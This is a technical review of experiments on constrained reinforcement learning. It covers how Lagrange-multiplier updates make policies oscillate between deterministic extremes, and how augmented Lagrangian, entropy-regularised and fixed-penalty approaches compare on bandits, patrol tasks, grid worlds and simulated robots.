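An agent usually learns its policy by trial and error while a second update raises the multiplier when the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it when the policy has room to spare. If the constrained optimum is strictly stochastic, the best policy for the current multiplier jumps from one deterministic policy to another as the multiplier crosses its optimal value. In theory, an agent that adapts quickly enough to changes in the multiplier should jump too, instead of settling on the right mixture. Several experiments show this behaviour. The smallest are the easiest to interpret because their optimum can be worked out by hand.

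### One state and two actions

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with a single state, two actions and no noise. Let $x$ be the probability of the first action. The return is $-x$, and the constraint requires $x$ to be at least 0.5, so the optimum is $x = 0.5$ and the optimal multiplier is 1. At update $k$, gradient steps change both variables:

$$x \leftarrow x + a_k(\lambda - 1), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + b_k\big(\tfrac12 - x\big),$$

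with $x$ kept between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ kept non-negative.

Szepesvári ran this twice. In one run, the steps for the policy $x$ shrank like $1/k$ and those for the multiplier $\lambda$ like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The policy soon became the slow variable and converged to 0.5, but the multiplier did not converge. The other run swapped the step sizes, so the multiplier became the slow variable and converged to 1, while $x$ kept swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies.

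A short calculation explains why. If the steps stay constant at small values $a$ and $b$, the quantity

$$\frac{(x-\frac12)^2}{a} + \frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{b}$$

hardly changes until one of the variables hits a limit. The pair therefore circles the solution along an ellipse instead of approaching it, and the swings in $x$ are $\sqrt{a/b}$ times as wide as the swings in $\lambda$. At update 10,000 of the successful run, $a$ is 1/10,000 and $b$ is 1/100, so $x$ swings a tenth as far as $\lambda$. The ratio keeps shrinking, and $x$ settles. With the step sizes swapped, the same thing happens to $\lambda$, and the policy never settles.

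Szepesvári notes that nearly all learning papers that update the policy and multiplier at different speeds update the multiplier more slowly, which fails here. When the multiplier was updated faster instead, the policy oscillated and converged slowly even in this tiny example, and Szepesvári knew of no complete analysis of this approach.

Regularization can also help, as an alternative to slowing the policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, tested a problem with two actions, in which the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns a "constraint reward" of 1. The constraint reward must average at least 0.7, so the optimum takes the second action with probability 0.7. A standard primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn, kept oscillating over 1,000 updates. Their method adds an entropy bonus with a temperature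 of 0.01 and a small quadratic penalty on the multiplier, and its policy settled near the optimum.

Because there is only one state, each update in this second method moves the policy straight to the entropy-regularised optimum for the current multiplier. The policy can settle because entropy smooths out the jump at the optimal multiplier. Near the solution, a multiplier step of 0.01 removes about a fifth of the remaining error in each update. A step of 0.1 would overshoot by more than the original error, and the policy would oscillate again.

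Lu and colleagues describe the result as convergence to zero constraint violation, which slightly overstates it. The penalty on the multiplier shifts the solution, and at their settings the method should take the second action with probability about 0.69.

### The patrol task

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran two methods on their monitoring problem. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the fair-coin policy is optimal.

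Their own method makes the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every combination of multipliers. During execution, it acts in rollouts of ten steps, and the multipliers still change after each one according to how much time the agent spent in each place. They ran 1,000 rollouts with a multiplier step size of 0.5 and plotted the last 20.

In those 20 rollouts, the agent's probability of staying in $R_1$ was always close to 0 or 1. It switched from one extreme to the other at rollout 989, just as the multiplier for $R_1$ rose above 1. The agent spent an average of one third of its time in $R_1$ over all rollouts, although it could not spend exactly a third there in any single ten-step rollout.

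That average follows from how the multipliers are updated. As long as a multiplier $\lambda$ never hits zero, it equals the step size $\eta$ times the total shortfall so far, so the average shortfall after $k$ rollouts is $\lambda/(\eta k)$. With $\lambda$ near 1, $\eta = 0.5$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.002. Any method that keeps the multipliers bounded will meet the requirements on average in the long run, even if its policy never resembles the optimal one.

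The multipliers also give the agent a memory of where it has fallen short, which serves the same purpose as randomisation in the fair-coin policy. The result is consistent with the theorem because the penalised reward changes throughout the run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore promise a good trajectory rather than a good final policy. If someone stopped the updates and kept the latest policy, the agent would neglect $R_1$ or $R_2$.

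The second method, a primal-dual one, takes a single gradient step on the policy instead of looking up the best policy for the new multipliers. It ran for 400,000 rollouts with a multiplier step of 0.0025. The policy still switched between extremes, but with a delay. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy switched only at about rollout 390,000 because the agent had to relearn how to stay in $R_1$. If an agent never visited $R_1$ during a delay of 8,000 rollouts, the multiplier would rise by $0.0025 \times \tfrac13 \times 8{,}000 \approx 6.7$. With longer delays, the agent therefore breaks the constraint for longer at a time, even though the long-run average is still right.

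The two runs use different methods, and the multiplier step in one is 200 times that in the other, which accounts for part of the difference in speed. But both policies move between deterministic extremes, as the theory predicts for this problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tried a larger version, in which the agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. They trained the agent for a million iterations and then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four requirements, most of them comfortably.

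This shows that the method works with continuous positions and an approximate policy, but it is a much weaker test of the tie. The agent has no reward to maximise beyond meeting the requirements, which take up only half of its time. Many policies therefore meet them with time left over, and the agent never has to find a unique mixture.

### Grid worlds

The next larger experiment, from the augmented Lagrangian paper by Lu and colleagues, uses a modified version of Cliff World, a textbook task in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. This version has 21 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each fall, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 0.17.

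The return and the constraint violation both oscillated with a standard primal-dual method but moved smoothly towards the optimum with the augmented Lagrangian. Since there is only one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, so a wrong choice in a single state may be enough to cause the oscillations.

Lu and colleagues then compared their method with others designed to make the final policy converge. Two of these use entropy regularisation and also converged without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD, the method from Moskovitz and colleagues, oscillated rapidly at first and then converged. A fourth method never reached the optimum. The augmented Lagrangian is therefore one of several ways to stop the oscillation. The successful methods all add a term that either makes the objective more than a fixed scalar reward or adjusts each update for the expected change in the other.

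The reported results for each method use the step sizes that gave the smallest gap in return, among those tried whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. This is a fair way to choose a policy for use, but an oscillating method can pass the test by luck if the run ends as the policy crosses the right mixture, so the full training curves are better evidence than the final scores.

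In another test, the agent represented its 84 state-action pairs with only 60 numerical features, so it could no longer set each probability separately. The augmented Lagrangian still converged reliably. ReLOAD and a regularised primal-dual method did poorly, although the latter has comparable theoretical guarantees. PPO-Lag, a popular method, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian despite having no such guarantee. Theoretical guarantees evidently did not predict performance well once the agent had to approximate.

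The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues repeats the comparison with the newer entropy-based method, on the cliff world and a 25-state treasure hunt with two landmines. After 50 warm-up iterations to bring the first policy close to its target, the new method converged steadily on both tasks. Each of its updates changes the policy once, whereas the augmented Lagrangian in these tests needed 100 policy updates per multiplier update.

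### Simulated robots

PPO-Lag, also a standard baseline for larger tasks, combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, with an adjustable multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a small change to existing PPO code that hides a serious difficulty. The agent breaks the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too strongly.

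Lu and colleagues compared the augmented Lagrangian with PPO-Lag on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for learning under constraints. In these tasks, a robot has to run forward while keeping a speed-based cost at or below 25. They also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each update to a small change that should respect the constraint. They ran two versions of the augmented Lagrangian, one built on PPO and one on softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), a newer algorithm. Each method learned from ten million samples with five random seeds.

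The table gives the final policy's average return and, in brackets, how far its cost exceeded the budget. A negative number in brackets means the agent stayed within the budget.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian with SPMA | 3,202 (−2.7) | 2,933 (−0.7) | 1,687 (−6.1) |
| Augmented Lagrangian with PPO | 3,043 (+2.4) | 2,934 (−7.1) | 1,644 (−9.9) |
| PPO-Lag | 3,224 (−5.0) | 3,010 (−7.7) | 1,675 (−6.6) |
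| CPO | 3,011 (−11.3) | 2,686 (+6.2) | 1,683 (+3.9) |

The SPMA version and PPO-Lag are hard to tell apart. Their 95% confidence intervals for return overlap on all three tasks, and both stayed within the budget on average. Lu and colleagues report that the SPMA version stayed closest to the budget and oscillated least during training.

Their figures don't support their claim that the SPMA version had the lowest violations overall, including in the worst cases. On the ant and half-cheetah tasks, PPO-Lag's worst results were under the budget by 2.3 and 3.2, while the SPMA version's exceeded it by 7.2 and 1.9. PPO-Lag had the worse worst-case result only on the hopper task, where it exceeded the budget by 7.7 while the SPMA version stayed within it.

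The baselines in this comparison omit a common adjustment, which rescales the objective as the multiplier grows, because it has no theoretical support and the new method does not need it. Omitting it makes the comparison cleaner but may understate how well PPO-Lag performs in its usual form. CPO was also run with a single setting, while the other three methods were tuned over a range of settings. The new method's results still depended on step sizes, and its SPMA version was more sensitive than its PPO version to the step size for the multiplier.

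These tasks provide little evidence about the tie, because nobody knows the constrained optimum for these robots or whether it has to randomise. A running robot can adjust its speed by small amounts and exceed the speed limit for only part of a run, so it can probably use up most of a budget without randomising.

A large network also never finds the exact best policy for a given multiplier, so it need not jump between extreme deterministic policies. PPO-Lag's good results are therefore compatible with the theorem. They show that continually adjusting the multiplier in response to the measured cost can keep an approximate learner near its budget.

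### Tuning a fixed penalty

A designer who prefers a fixed penalty has to find its size by trial and error. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) measured how much work this takes in ordinary deep learning, where a network minimises its prediction errors subject to some requirement.

In one experiment, a small network had to classify handwritten digits using at most half of its weights. A penalty of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights in use and a penalty of 1 left 25.3%, so the researchers searched between the two by repeatedly halving the interval on a logarithmic scale.

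| Search step | Penalty | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Each step of the search required retraining the network, whereas earlier work they cite solved the same problem in a single run with an adjustable multiplier, which made that run only 1.6% longer. Strictly, the search had not quite finished, because the fifth network still used slightly more than half of its weights.

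Ramirez and colleagues warn that too large a penalty hurts performance by removing more weights than necessary. Their table does not show this, since training accuracy was 99.97% at both ends of the search. The effect might appear on a harder task or on new data.

The penalty was harder to set in their other experiment. A linear classifier had to assign at least 70% of its examples to class 0, although only half belonged there. They tried 19 penalties between 0.0001 and 100. Penalties of 1 and below had little effect, and the classifier put about 50% of examples in class 0. At 4.6 and above, it put nearly all of them there. Only a penalty of 2.15 gave a result in between, with 76% in class 0 and an accuracy of 74%.

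With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 19 step sizes over the same range resulted in between 69.75% and 70% of predictions being in class 0. Accuracy was about 80%, the highest possible when meeting the requirement forces a fifth of the predictions to be wrong. The step size affects how the multiplier reaches its value, but the update includes the 70% target, so a poorly chosen step size does less damage than a poorly chosen penalty.

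Neither experiment involves the tie. The share of weights in use changed gradually with the penalty, and even the classifier passed through an intermediate value, so a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty in both experiments. In the fast/slow problem, a finer search would only bring the designer closer to the penalty at which the policy jumps.

### A problem that no fixed penalty solves

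Ramirez and colleagues also describe a worse failure than the tie. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.6. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the best choice is the largest allowed $x$, where $\sin x = 0.6$ and $\cos x = 0.8$.

With a penalty $c$, the objective becomes $\cos x + c\sin x$. This function is concave over the range, so its minimum is always at an end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the constraint but has an objective of 1 instead of 0.8. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie, and the constrained optimum is still not a minimiser.

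The usual formula for the multiplier, which sets the derivative to zero at the constrained optimum, gives $c = 0.75$. The penalised objective is then 0.75 at $\pi/2$, 1 at 0 and 1.25 at the constrained optimum, so the constrained optimum is the worst point in the range. In the fast/slow problem with a multiplier of 2, by contrast, the constrained optimum ties with other policies.

The difference comes from randomisation. Suppose $x$ is drawn at random and has to respect the limit only on average. Choosing $\pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which is half the best value for a fixed $x$. At $c = 1$, this mixture has the same penalised value as $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$. Allowing random choices turns the concave example into a tie of the kind found in constrained MDPs, where the agent can always mix policies. A designer training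 a single neural network normally can't mix policies this way, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour.

An adjustable multiplier can solve the original problem, but only with some damping. Ramirez and colleagues explain that plain gradient updates would circle the solution indefinitely. They used a controller equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian and recovered the right $x$ for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. With a limit of 0.6, the strength of the quadratic term must exceed about 1.95 before the constrained optimum becomes even a local minimum, whereas any positive strength works in a finite constrained MDP.

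This example also shows that oscillation doesn't prove there is a tie, even though the theory predicts that a tie will cause it. Plain updates oscillate here although the constrained optimum is not tied with any other policy, and the entropy-regularised bandit would oscillate if the multiplier step were too large, although its optimum is unique. A tie is clearly the cause in the one-state simulation and the patrol task, where the exact solution is known and the policies visibly alternate between the tied extremes. It is also the likely cause in the cliff world, but this explanation is a guess for the simulated robots.

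### Randomising in real applications

All of these experiments use simulators or small datasets, so they don't show whether people who run real systems would accept a policy that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári expects resistance, because if chance decides what each visitor to a website sees, someone will ask who is accountable for the outcome and how to explain it. The same questions arise for self-driving cars. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choices reproducible, but the problems of accountability and explanation remain.

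How the agent randomises may also matter. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures that draw one policy from the whole training history, because every policy must be stored and the one drawn may break the constraint badly. A single stochastic policy avoids the storage, and in a long task its repeated random choices can average out within a run. In a task with only one choice, like the fast/slow problem, the stochastic policy exceeds the budget as often as the mixture.
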